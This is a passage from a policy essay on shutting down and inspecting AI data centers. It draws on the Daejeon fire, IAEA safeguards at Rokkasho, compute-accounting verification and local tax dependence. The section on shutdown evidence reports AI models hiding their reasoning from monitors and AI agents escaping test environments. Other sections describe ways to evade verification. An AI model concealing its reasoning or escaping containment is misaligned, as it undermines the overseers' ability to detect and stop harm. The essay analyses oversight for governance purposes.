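Full recovery took 95 days. The fire caused much of the delay, because staff had to clean soot out of equipment, buy new machines and restore data by hand. An orderly shutdown of an undamaged building would be much quicker to reverse. But even on the floors below the fire, staff first had to repair the cooling and restart the network, and they didn't start trying to bring systems back until nearly 38 hours after the shutdown was complete.

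Government employees permanently lost about 858 terabytes of work files, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. That averages almost 7 gigabytes for each of the 125,000 users. State auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $250 million), nearly six times the data center's own estimate.

The agency that runs the Daejeon center has about 300 officials and 1,000 contractors, so the center was not short of people. People on the site started the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that unlicensed subcontractors had failed to switch off the power to the battery rack.

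Security rules also kept out people who might have helped. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the data center, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The agency's acting chief later told parliament that building plans were hard to get during the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025).

### When nobody can afford to stop

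The officials in Daejeon had little choice, because the servers might have overheated. An operator of an AI system that seems to work can always wait for more evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, argues that an off switch solves the problem only if people can detect the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. The more a society relies on a system, the harder it is to meet the last condition.

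A hospital might let an AI system schedule its operations. In the first month, the staff who used to do the scheduling could take over within an hour. After five years, those people have left, the hospital handles twice as many patients, and nobody remembers how to plan a day by hand, so although staff can still switch the system off as before, they would have to cancel surgery to do it.

Uncertainty makes the decision even harder. Suppose an emergency stop cost as much as the Daejeon fire, and the operator thought there was a 1% chance that the AI was about to cause serious harm. On average, stopping the AI would be worth the cost only if the harm exceeded 35 trillion won, a hundred times the cost of the stop. A fallback that cut the cost of a stop by 90% would lower that threshold to 3.5 trillion won, so the operator could act on much weaker evidence.

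The failure-mode analysis doesn't measure any of this. It lists factors that affect the ability to intervene, including dependence and fallback capacity, but gives no formula for combining them. It does usefully distinguish between a separate way of providing the service, which makes a shutdown less disruptive, and extra copies of the faulty AI, which make a shutdown harder to carry out. For example, running the same model at two sites protects an operator against a fire at one site, but not against a fault in the model.

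Developers are handing AI systems more work that people would have to take back if the systems were switched off. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain. If the estimate is about right, switching Claude off would mean people had to take over leading about a quarter of that work.

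Evidence of a problem may also become harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Operators who used to read that reasoning for warning signs will have less evidence to justify an expensive shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, so the computer someone needs to switch off may not be in the developer's building.

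### Who may order a stop?

A company can stop its own computers at any time, subject to its contracts with customers. Outsiders need a law or a court order, and most laws that could stop a data center are about something other than AI.

Fire officials in most American states can have a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate danger to life or property. This power would cover a burning battery room, but probably not an AI model running in the building that was doing harm somewhere else.

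Workplace safety inspectors' power to stop dangerous work depends on people being there. If an employer won't fix an imminent danger, OSHA can ask a federal court to keep workers away from it. Mine inspectors can order everyone out of a dangerous area without going to a judge. Such an order usually stops the mine, which can't run without miners. A data center with no staff would have nobody to send out, so the computers would keep running.

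Grid operators can cut off customers when electricity is short. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that allows them to be cut off. A site with its own generators could keep computing.

Judges can order a company to stop running a model and punish the company if it refuses. But somebody first has to persuade a judge that the company is breaking the law or is about to cause harm, which is difficult for outsiders who can't examine the model.

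Among **AI regulators**, the European Commission has the most relevant power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That would take the model off the European market, but it wouldn't switch off a copy the developer was using for its own research in Ohio.

American officials have nothing equivalent. Stix and colleagues note that California's SB 53 covers loss of control over AI, but the law doesn't let the state order a shutdown. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down the models they controlled and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer, but none had become law by December 4,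 2026.

None of these laws gives a technician on the night shift a clear right to act alone. SB 53 protects whistleblowers for reporting a danger but not for acting on it, so someone who pressed the power-off button without permission could be fired and sued for damages.

### People who could take over

An operator could prepare for a stop by keeping a crew at the site and training other people to do the AI's work while it is off. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and sickness are included, so two people on every shift would require about ten. Their wages would be a small cost for a campus worth billions of dollars but a large one for an unstaffed site like AOL's.

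The crew would need written authority to cut the power, and instructions on what to leave running, such as the cooling. They would also need to understand how the systems work together. South Korea's task force on the fire concluded that the agency in Daejeon lacked experts with that understanding, even though it had 1,300 officials and contractors.

Giving more people access to the off switch also increases the risk that someone will use it by mistake, or because they were bribed or threatened. Requiring two people to agree would reduce that risk but cause some delay.

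Training people to do the AI's work is a much bigger job, but the Daejeon fire shows it can succeed. The fire shut down South Korea's infectious disease reporting system for a month. The disease control agency told doctors to phone in the most urgent cases, and within a day it set up online forms for less urgent ones. Clinics called or faxed local health centers, whose staff filled in the forms. They recorded 3,913 cases in the main categories, about 95% of the 4,098 that the repaired system later showed for the same period.

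The fallback worked because health workers already knew which diseases to report and whom to call. It also relied on forms run by the internet companies Naver and Google, whose computers were not in the building that burned. If an AI model failed everywhere at once, a fallback that used the same model would fail too.

Drills can show whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, tests its backup data center by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. South Korea now requires public bodies with backup systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. The company told the task force that such drills need the support of the organization's head because they interrupt real services.

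## How could a site without staff be inspected?

Some nuclear plants contain rooms that nobody can enter after start-up because the radiation could be fatal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still have to check that no plutonium from those rooms is used in a bomb. They first inspected such a plant in 1969, and their methods are the closest precedent for inspecting a data center that runs without staff.

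### Checking rooms before they close

A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it and separates out the plutonium and uranium. Machines do this work inside thick-walled rooms called cells. Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho could process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about eight times as much as the country's earlier plant at Tokai. 埼玉新聞's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026), a Japanese newspaper report from June, gives no expected end date for the regulator's design review. But the IAEA began planning its inspections at Rokkasho in 1987, and tests with used fuel have already contaminated some of the cells.

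Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe what inspectors did while they could still get in. The IAEA calls this work design information verification. The country hands over the plans, and inspectors compare them with the real building and look for anything the plans leave out, such as an extra pipe that could carry plutonium away. At Rokkasho, they:

1. chose fewer than 100 tanks, out of hundreds, that mattered for tracking plutonium, and checked the calibration of their gauges
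2. traced the most important pipes and recorded where they went
3. scanned equipment in three dimensions with a laser, so that a later scan could show any changes
4. rechecked a random selection of equipment just before the cells closed for good.

Testing before start-up also exposed a serious flaw in the tank where the plant takes its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Air was collecting under metal sleeves around the measuring tubes, which made the pressure readings wrong. The operator cut the sleeves away at the IAEA's request. The work was slow and expensive, but it would have been far harder once radioactive fuel had been through the tank.

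Inspectors couldn't check everything, so they checked the most important features fully and the others only at random. They would face the same choice with a sealed capsule like Microsoft's undersea data center. They could count the servers before it was closed, then put a seal on the hatch and a meter on the power cable.

### Watching a closed room

Once a cell closes, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and unattended instruments. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems, including 12 cameras above the fuel storage pools and six under water to check that transport casks leave empty. More than 50 other systems measure or monitor the material, such as radiation detectors in the canals that show whether fuel is moving in or out.

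Seals and cameras together provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors trust an earlier check instead of repeating it. In a data center, an inspector who counted a rack's chips in January could skip that rack in June if its seal was intact and the camera had never stopped recording.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* lists what monitoring equipment needs from a building, and a lights-out data hall would lack some of it. Cameras need reliable lighting day and night. The equipment needs its own power supply, so that the operator can switch off a machine for repairs without switching off the camera that watches it. The electronics should be where inspectors can reach them, which could be outside the hall. One advantage of an empty hall is that any movement on camera is worth investigating.

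### What the instruments can miss

The IAEA estimates that measurements at a reprocessing plant have an uncertainty of perhaps 1 to 2%. Japan's Rokkasho plant could produce up to 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1% error that always ran in the same direction would hide 80 kilograms a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a nuclear bomb. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), a press release against the plant, warned that inspectors could miss the loss of tens of kilograms a year.

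Ehinger and Johnson agree that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium. The IAEA therefore added short-notice visits and other checks on whether the plant was running as its operator had declared. A thief would have to exploit the errors in the accounts and also get the plutonium past the cameras and radiation detectors, which is much harder.

The equipment also caused problems. Inspectors spent a lot of time reviewing camera footage, even with software to help. Most of the instruments originally had little protection against false data, and adding it later was expensive. At an older, smaller plant in Germany, inspectors could see at a glance what the plant was doing from lines on paper charts, but at newer plants they had to search databases.

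Rokkasho is the IAEA's most ambitious use of unattended equipment, yet after describing all of its systems, Ehinger and Johnson call the observations of well-trained inspectors in the plant "the most valuable resource". Rokkasho therefore offers little support for replacing inspectors with sensors.

Inspectors also need to be involved early. At Tokai the IAEA had little or no say in the design, and Ehinger and Johnson say installing data lines in a finished plant is nearly impossible. At Rokkasho the IAEA saw the plans early but didn't yet know what it needed, and the operator's contracts made changes difficult. In 2005 the IAEA started work on a similar system for the fuel factory next door, which Chew, Emmer and colleagues say is still under construction. Companies build data centers much faster than that, so AI inspectors would need a standard list of requirements before a project reached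 them.

### Counting chip-hours instead of kilograms

An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a computation leaves nothing to weigh. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a substitute called compute accounting. It tracks chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour:

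1. Inspectors count the chips and work out how many chip-hours the site has available.
2. The operator lists every job and the chip-hours it used.
3. Inspectors check that the listed jobs really ran as described.
4. The site passes if the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden job, such as training a very large model.

Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 99% of those hours, the missing 1% would equal 1,000 chips running all month. As with plutonium, the same percentage error would leave more unaccounted for at a larger site.

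Checking the jobs is the hardest step. In one method, proof of training, the developer regularly saves copies of an unfinished model. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. Both sides have to trust the computer that does this, because the developer doesn't want the model stolen and the inspector doesn't want a rigged result. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current versions are not provably secure, so a determined cheat might be able to fake the records.

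### Which methods are ready?

International rules that would need such checks are still only proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how countries could enforce them, for example a rule that nobody may widely release a powerful model before testing it for dangerous abilities. They cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that an operator's declared work was what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared work at known or hidden sites. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

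| Layer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran, from its own records | Activity hidden by a flaw that the chip's maker built in | Basic features exist; secure versions need research |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Work that needs little traffic between chips | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
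| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | Fake jobs designed to match the readings | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything an employee knows and will report | Cheating by a small, loyal group | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Hard to know; other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

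Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But the most usable layers for now are the last three, which depend largely on people. Removing staff would weaken those first, because five people can keep a secret more easily than 500 and inspectors can't interview robots. The damage would be smaller if the developer's research offices kept their staff.

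Ansari examines the hardware in more detail and rates 20 methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". These matter most for inspecting a site:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The number and type of chips | Anything that happens between visits | Now |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Whether the computers are training AI or, say, modeling the climate | Now, for rough detection |
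| Cloud company records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Chips that a developer owns and runs itself | Now |
| Software that classifies jobs | Training, with 95% accuracy in tests | Jobs disguised as something else or split between companies | Now, if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner | What registered chips are doing | Near term |
| Location checks | Chips moved to another region | What the chips are doing | Near term |
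| Meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | What the computing was for | Needs research |
| Proof of training | A false account of how a developer trained a model | Training that the developer never declared | Needs research |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send false answers from somewhere else.

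Ansari finds that most of the methods a treaty would need are the least developed, although physical inspection is an exception. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras instead of waiting for chips that can prove where they are. Sending inspectors may therefore be the quickest way to inspect a site without staff.

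The two works disagree more about limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links would carry enough data for a finished model to answer questions, but not enough to train a large model efficiently across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology.

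Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits on the surrounding equipment as near-term. Ansari also cites research on training methods that need only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If those methods keep improving, slow links will no longer prevent large training jobs, and an agreement that relied on slow links could become obsolete.

### Checking 300 racks out of 6,000

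Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so the IAEA often picks items at random. Suppose a data center has 6,000 racks and inspectors check 300 of them, or 5%. Each irregular rack then has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. If six racks are irregular, the chance that all six are left out is about 0.95^6, or 0.735, so inspectors have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. With 60 irregular racks, that chance rises to about 95%.

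| Irregular racks | Chance of finding at least one | If inspectors recognize only half of the irregular racks they check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 6 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |

The middle column rests on three assumptions:

- The list of 6,000 racks is complete, with no hidden room.
- The choice is truly random, and the operator can't predict it or move equipment during the visit.
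- Inspectors always recognize an irregular rack when they check one.

Inspectors would need to check nearly 2,400 racks, about 40% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six irregular racks. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what six racks could do. If each held 72 chips, as Nvidia's GB300 racks do, six would hold 432 chips and 60 would hold 4,320. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips, and inspectors who checked 300 racks would be quite likely to find a violation of that size.

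An operator could try to avoid detection by hiding six racks at each of ten such data centers and connecting them over the internet. If inspectors checked 300 racks at every site, their chance of finding at least one irregular rack somewhere would again be about 95%. The chance would be lower if some of the sites were never inspected.

Random checks are also much better at finding some kinds of cheating than others. The IAEA distinguishes between a "gross defect", where all or most of the declared material is missing, a "partial defect", where some is missing, and a "bias defect", where only a small fraction is. In a data center, a gross defect might be an empty rack, a partial defect might be a rack missing a third of its chips, and a bias defect might be 1% of every rack's time going to a secret job. That would add up to the work of 60 racks, but inspectors could open all 6,000 and find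 nothing irregular. They would need accurate accounts of chip-hours to notice it.

### Letting inspectors in without letting secrets out

Protecting an AI model means letting fewer people into the building. Someone who stole a finished model's files could run it without paying to train it. Any inspector could be a spy or accidentally reveal something useful to a rival, and monitoring devices might give hackers a new way in. These are serious reasons to restrict inspection, but an operator with something to hide could give the same ones.

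Reprocessing plants face a similar conflict, because their drawings could help someone build a bomb or copy a company's technology. One compromise is to keep sensitive drawings at the plant, in an area that the operator controls and the IAEA has sealed. Inspectors can consult them there and know that nobody has altered them. A developer could store its training records in the same way. At Rokkasho, inspectors could often verify a secret design indirectly by watching tests and examining the equipment around it.

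Other compromises would let inspectors check a model without seeing it. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run code even the computer's owner can't read. The two sides could agree on a safety test, run the model through it there and release only the result. Ansari says these environments don't yet work for jobs spread across many AI chips, and attackers can sometimes work out protected data from a chip's power use. Scher and Thiergart also propose data centers that both sides trust, where inspectors could repeat parts of a developer's work without leaking it.

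Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep a model inside one closely monitored data center and use strong security to stop copies from leaving. Inspectors would then know where every copy was running, which the developer also needs to know to prevent theft. The two sides would still have to agree on who controls the monitoring equipment.

Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA shared equipment with the operator and the Japanese government to save money and space, but that proving the data was genuine turned out to be difficult and expensive. They therefore recommend that each side have its own instruments wherever possible. They also say the operator should normally submit its figures before seeing the inspectors' measurements, so that it can't adjust its figures to match.

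Inspection also gives power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to large-scale AI. If a monitoring system can also shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Without such limits, a system meant to stop companies or countries from misusing AI could let one government switch off another's computers.

### Are large sites easier to oversee?

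A huge data center may be one of the easiest places to oversee AI, even if it is closed to the public. It stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that outsiders can detect. Its chips come from a small number of factories, and a government can restrict who buys them. Inspecting a million chips would be far easier at ten campuses than at 10,000 offices.

That is a good argument for concentrating the training of the largest models, at least for now. It gets weaker in several situations that Ansari describes:

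- **Training spreads out.** Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one case, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most capable models.
- **Training needs fewer chips.** More efficient methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing needed for its original training, so even a dangerous adaptation might not need a large site.
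- **The model leaves.** If a developer publishes a model's files, people can copy them and run them elsewhere, and nobody can recall them.
- **More countries make advanced chips.** A government that can't control the supply has less power to insist on registries or built-in meters.

Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. If work had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, governments could be losing the power to require them as manufacturing becomes less concentrated.

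Several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training job, so Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centers. Inspectors would record chips as they left the factory and track where they went. Splitting the chips among many buildings wouldn't hide them, though it would still mean a lot of inspections.

Having fewer, larger data centers also helps only if inspectors can get in. The IAEA depends on countries' consent, and a government that refuses inspectors can keep them out of one enormous data center as easily as a thousand small ones. Inspectors couldn't visit a data center in orbit even with the builder's consent, so they would need to check the equipment before launch.

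## Can a place built for machines be opened to people again?

American city streets are a well-documented example of a shared place that people gave over to machines and later partly took back. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes the streets before cars dominated them, when people crossed wherever they liked, vendors sold goods from pushcarts, and children played in the road. In 1910 most people, including many motorists, would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving. The median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour in 1906, and a Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists".

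Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Parents and police officers mostly wanted to restrict cars, while car dealers, motor clubs and taxi companies wanted pedestrians to keep out of the way.

### How crossing the street became an offense

"Jay" was an insulting word for someone from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. People first used "jaywalker" for pedestrians who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motorists later used it for anyone who crossed the road away from a corner.

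Laws against jaywalking achieved little at first. In 1912, Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a collection of excerpts on the historian's work. But when the police there tried to keep people out of the road, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

Ridicule worked better. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In 1920, safety campaigners in San Francisco pulled people into mock trials on the street. In New York, campaigners handed out 600,000 cards with instructions on where to cross, and in a parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. By 1930 most Americans accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

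Norton argues that people had to change their minds about what a street was for before engineers could rebuild it for speed. This bears on the fourth premise of the argument about buildings, that the change is hard to reverse. If new rules and habits came before the rebuilding, a city can start to reverse them without tearing up its streets.

### Cincinnati votes on a speed limiter

Cincinnati came closest to building a restriction into the car itself. In 1917 the city limited cars to 8 miles per hour in its business district, but they were soon killing more than 100 people a year, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Then 42,000 people signed petitions in 1923 for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour.

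The local car industry paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the ordinance by 7 to 1. The signers made up more than a tenth of the population. If all of them had voted yes, a 7-to-1 defeat would have required 336,000 votes in a city of fewer than 420,000 people, including children. Many signers must therefore have changed their minds or not voted.

In a survey published in 1926, police chiefs favored requiring speed governors on cars by 318 to 161. But after Cincinnati, the car industry organized to change how people thought about streets, and no later petition threatened it as seriously in the years Norton describes. Opponents of data centers have done far better in local votes, winning 46 of 49 so far in 2026.

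### Taking some of the street back

New York returned part of Broadway to pedestrians in 2009 by closing it to cars at Times Square, at first with little more than traffic barrels and folding chairs. The city's transportation department later reported 35% fewer pedestrian injuries in the area.

Since January 2025 New York has also charged drivers, generally $9 at peak hours, to enter local streets in Manhattan south of 60th Street (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). Passenger traffic has fallen by 21% and ambulances arrive more than a minute sooner (King, 2026, *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute*).

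The toll's effect on speed is harder to determine. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, cites a working paper that found travel in the zone was 11% faster, though Kessler's organization campaigns for policies like the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares three measures. The city's figures for yellow taxis show speeds falling, the state's before-and-after figures show them rising, and a study using Google Maps estimates that traffic is faster than it would have been without the toll. The Google Maps study comes closest to separating the toll's effect from other influences on traffic, such as roadworks or a busier economy.

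Air quality barely changed. Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan*, notes that virtually none of the changes in measured pollution were statistically significant. Opponents had predicted dirtier air beside highways outside the zone, but the city's health department found no increase in pollution there.

New York did this with cameras and a toll, without building new streets. According to Kessler, public opinion shifted in favor of the toll soon after it began. But most of the space between the sidewalks is still used for vehicles, so the reversal remains small a century after the jaywalking campaigns.

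### Where the comparison fails

Streets were public before cars arrived, so pedestrians could claim an old right to use them. Most data centers stand on private land that neighbors never had a right to enter. Opening a data center to the public would mean creating a new right of access, which is harder to argue for than restoring an old one.

The politics differ even more, because cars carried voters, and anyone who bought one gained a personal reason to defend cars' use of the street. A data center employs few people and admits few others, so hardly anyone would miss a particular one, especially if its owner moved its services to another building. Politically, a data center should be easier to close or restrict than a street was to take back from cars.

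The nearest equivalent to the motorist is the local taxpayer. A household that never enters a data center may still pay lower taxes because of it, and can vote accordingly.

### What wears out and what stays

A highway can last for decades with repairs, but most of the money in a data center goes to equipment that its owner soon has to replace. The architect Marina Otero Verzier estimates that a $10 billion campus would contain $6 billion of computing equipment and only $1.5 billion of land and buildings. Replacing the equipment every five years would cost $1.2 billion a year, so about every 15 months the owner would spend as much on equipment as the land and buildings originally cost.

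Much of the equipment in a new data center will be obsolete within a decade, whether its owners replace it after three years or keep it for eight. The money already spent is therefore a weaker reason to keep the data center open than it seems on opening day.

Owners can usually replace servers inside an existing building without a new zoning decision. A town that wants to use each replacement as a chance to renegotiate how the site operates has to write that into the original permit.

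Power lines, substations and water mains last much longer, and utilities usually recover their cost from customers over decades. If a data center closes early, its neighbors could end up paying for lines that nobody uses. Since 2025, American Electric Power's Ohio utility has required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes a closure less costly for everyone else, but also gives the owner a reason to keep the data center running until the contract ends.

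### Loudoun County's tax bill

Loudoun County, Virginia, claims the highest concentration of data centers in the world, and its government may find them harder to give up than their owners would. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that the county gets almost 40% of its tax revenue from them. Other figures differ mainly because they are shares of different totals:

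| Source | Data centers' share |
|---|---|
| Rizer (2025), in *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, slides from the county's economic development office | 38% of general fund revenue, from less than 3% of the land |
| Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), from a residents' group | 45% of local taxes, and 69% of the increase in taxes |

The money has paid for schools and roads and let the county cut other taxes. Its property tax fell from $1.285 per $100 of a home's assessed value in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 by 2026. On a house worth $700,000, the lower rate saves the owner $3,360 a year.

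Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reports that Loudoun expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year. The county has about 440,000 residents, so replacing that money would take roughly $3,000 from each of them. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if it stopped the data centers. That would cover only about a sixth of the share for a household of three.

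Loudoun has also needed to keep approving new data centers to maintain its tax revenue, because equipment loses value as it ages and brings in less tax. When the county tried to restrict data centers, it also had to deal with its earlier approvals. On September 1, the county board delayed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 projects that those approvals still protected, according to *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026).

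The county has started to prepare for lower revenue, but its savings may cover only a small loss. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes an early plan to set aside more than $70 million, after revenue fell short of the county's estimate because owners were slow to upgrade their equipment. At this year's rate, data centers bring in that much in about 20 days, and their taxes will supply most of the fund.

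A more promising step is to spend data center revenue on one-time purchases. Loudoun's six-year construction program now uses $1.25 billion of local taxes, up from $903 million, which reduces the need to borrow. If data center revenue falls, the county can build less. But the 2027 budget also adds 234 staff positions, whose salaries the county will have to pay every year.

The dependence is spreading beyond the places that host most of the buildings. In June, Virginia approved the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that some of the money will help close budget gaps for transit in Arlington and Alexandria and for schools in Fairfax County. Legislators from those places now have their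 own reason to protect the industry.

A government can tax existing data centers more heavily while making new ones harder to build. Prince William County, which moved to end by-right construction in September, also raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100. Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a county supervisor's message to residents, presents the increase as a welcome shift of the burden from residents to data centers. The added revenue could soften the effect of a slowdown in building, but it also makes the county rely more on its existing data centers.

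### Umatilla's emergency

In October 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered state regulators to pause air and water permits for new and expanding data centers until July. The city of Umatilla responded by declaring an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss". Five of the six council members voted for it, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects operating or in development, about a fifth of Oregon's total.

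City officials estimated that the pause would cost $2.5 million a year in tax payments, plus $12 million in water infrastructure. On November 11 the city and Umatilla County asked a judge to make regulators resume work on permits. OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reports that they also cited more than $1.2 billion in private investment under negotiation in their petition. They argue that Kotek changed no environmental rules, so regulators still have to judge each application on its merits.

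Umatilla was reacting to the loss of money it had expected, some of which mattered for plans such as a new police station. The pause did not close any data centers, and city staff told the council that the city's reserves were healthy. A town that treats slower growth as an emergency would probably fight much harder against closing one.

Not all residents share the council's view. OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) reports that at the sparsely attended meeting, Mary Cahill wondered whether the town had come to rely too heavily on the industry. In Hillsboro, Oregon's main technology hub, officials welcomed the push to slow construction. Dependence on the industry doesn't determine every local government's position, but in Umatilla it led the elected council to defend buildings that few of its voters can enter.

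### Permits that leave a way out

Some existing agreements make it harder to change course. Box Elder County's consent to Stratos was irrevocable. The nonprofit Oregon Rural Action found that nine local governments in eastern Oregon, including the city and county of Umatilla, had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon. OPB reports that the agreements renew automatically every three years and stay in force for five years after either side ends them.

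Other industries have terms that work the opposite way, and officials could adapt them for data centers.

**Cleanup bonds.** Since 1977 federal law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start surface mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they don't. A similar bond for a data center could pay for removing generators, fuel tanks and batteries after a bankruptcy, but it would not let a town close a profitable site.

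Data center permits could expire, as federal licenses for private hydroelectric dams do after at most 50 years. In 1997 regulators refused to renew the license of the Edwards Dam in Maine and ordered its removal, and by 1999 workers had breached the dam, which had stood since 1837. A 15-year permit would last through three sets of computers, each used for five years, although lenders might want a longer term to recover the cost of the building. Officials would then have to act to keep the site open, rather than to close it as they do now. But a county that relies on the tax money would probably renew the permit, so the decision might need to involve a state agency or a public vote.

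A permit could require a data center to have floors, exits and service areas suited to another use, and a plan for converting it. The physical conversion might be manageable, but the loss of value would be large. Rizer puts the average assessed value of a Loudoun data center at $858 per square foot, and that of the next most valuable use, general commercial property, at $258. At those values, conversion would cut the building's taxable value by 70%, not counting the lost tax on its computers.

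**Rights of entry and information.** In 2000 the Stillwater Mining Company signed a binding "good neighbor agreement" with three community groups in Montana. Under the agreement, the company gives the groups information about its mines and pays for independent experts to advise them. A town could ask a data center developer for the same terms, plus the right to send in its own engineer to check the water meters and generators. That right would have to bind later owners so that it survived a sale. It would also have to override any nondisclosure agreement, so that the engineer could report the readings to residents. In 2017 an Amazon representative refused to give the city of Hermiston, near Umatilla, data on the company's wastewater unless the city signed a nondisclosure agreement.
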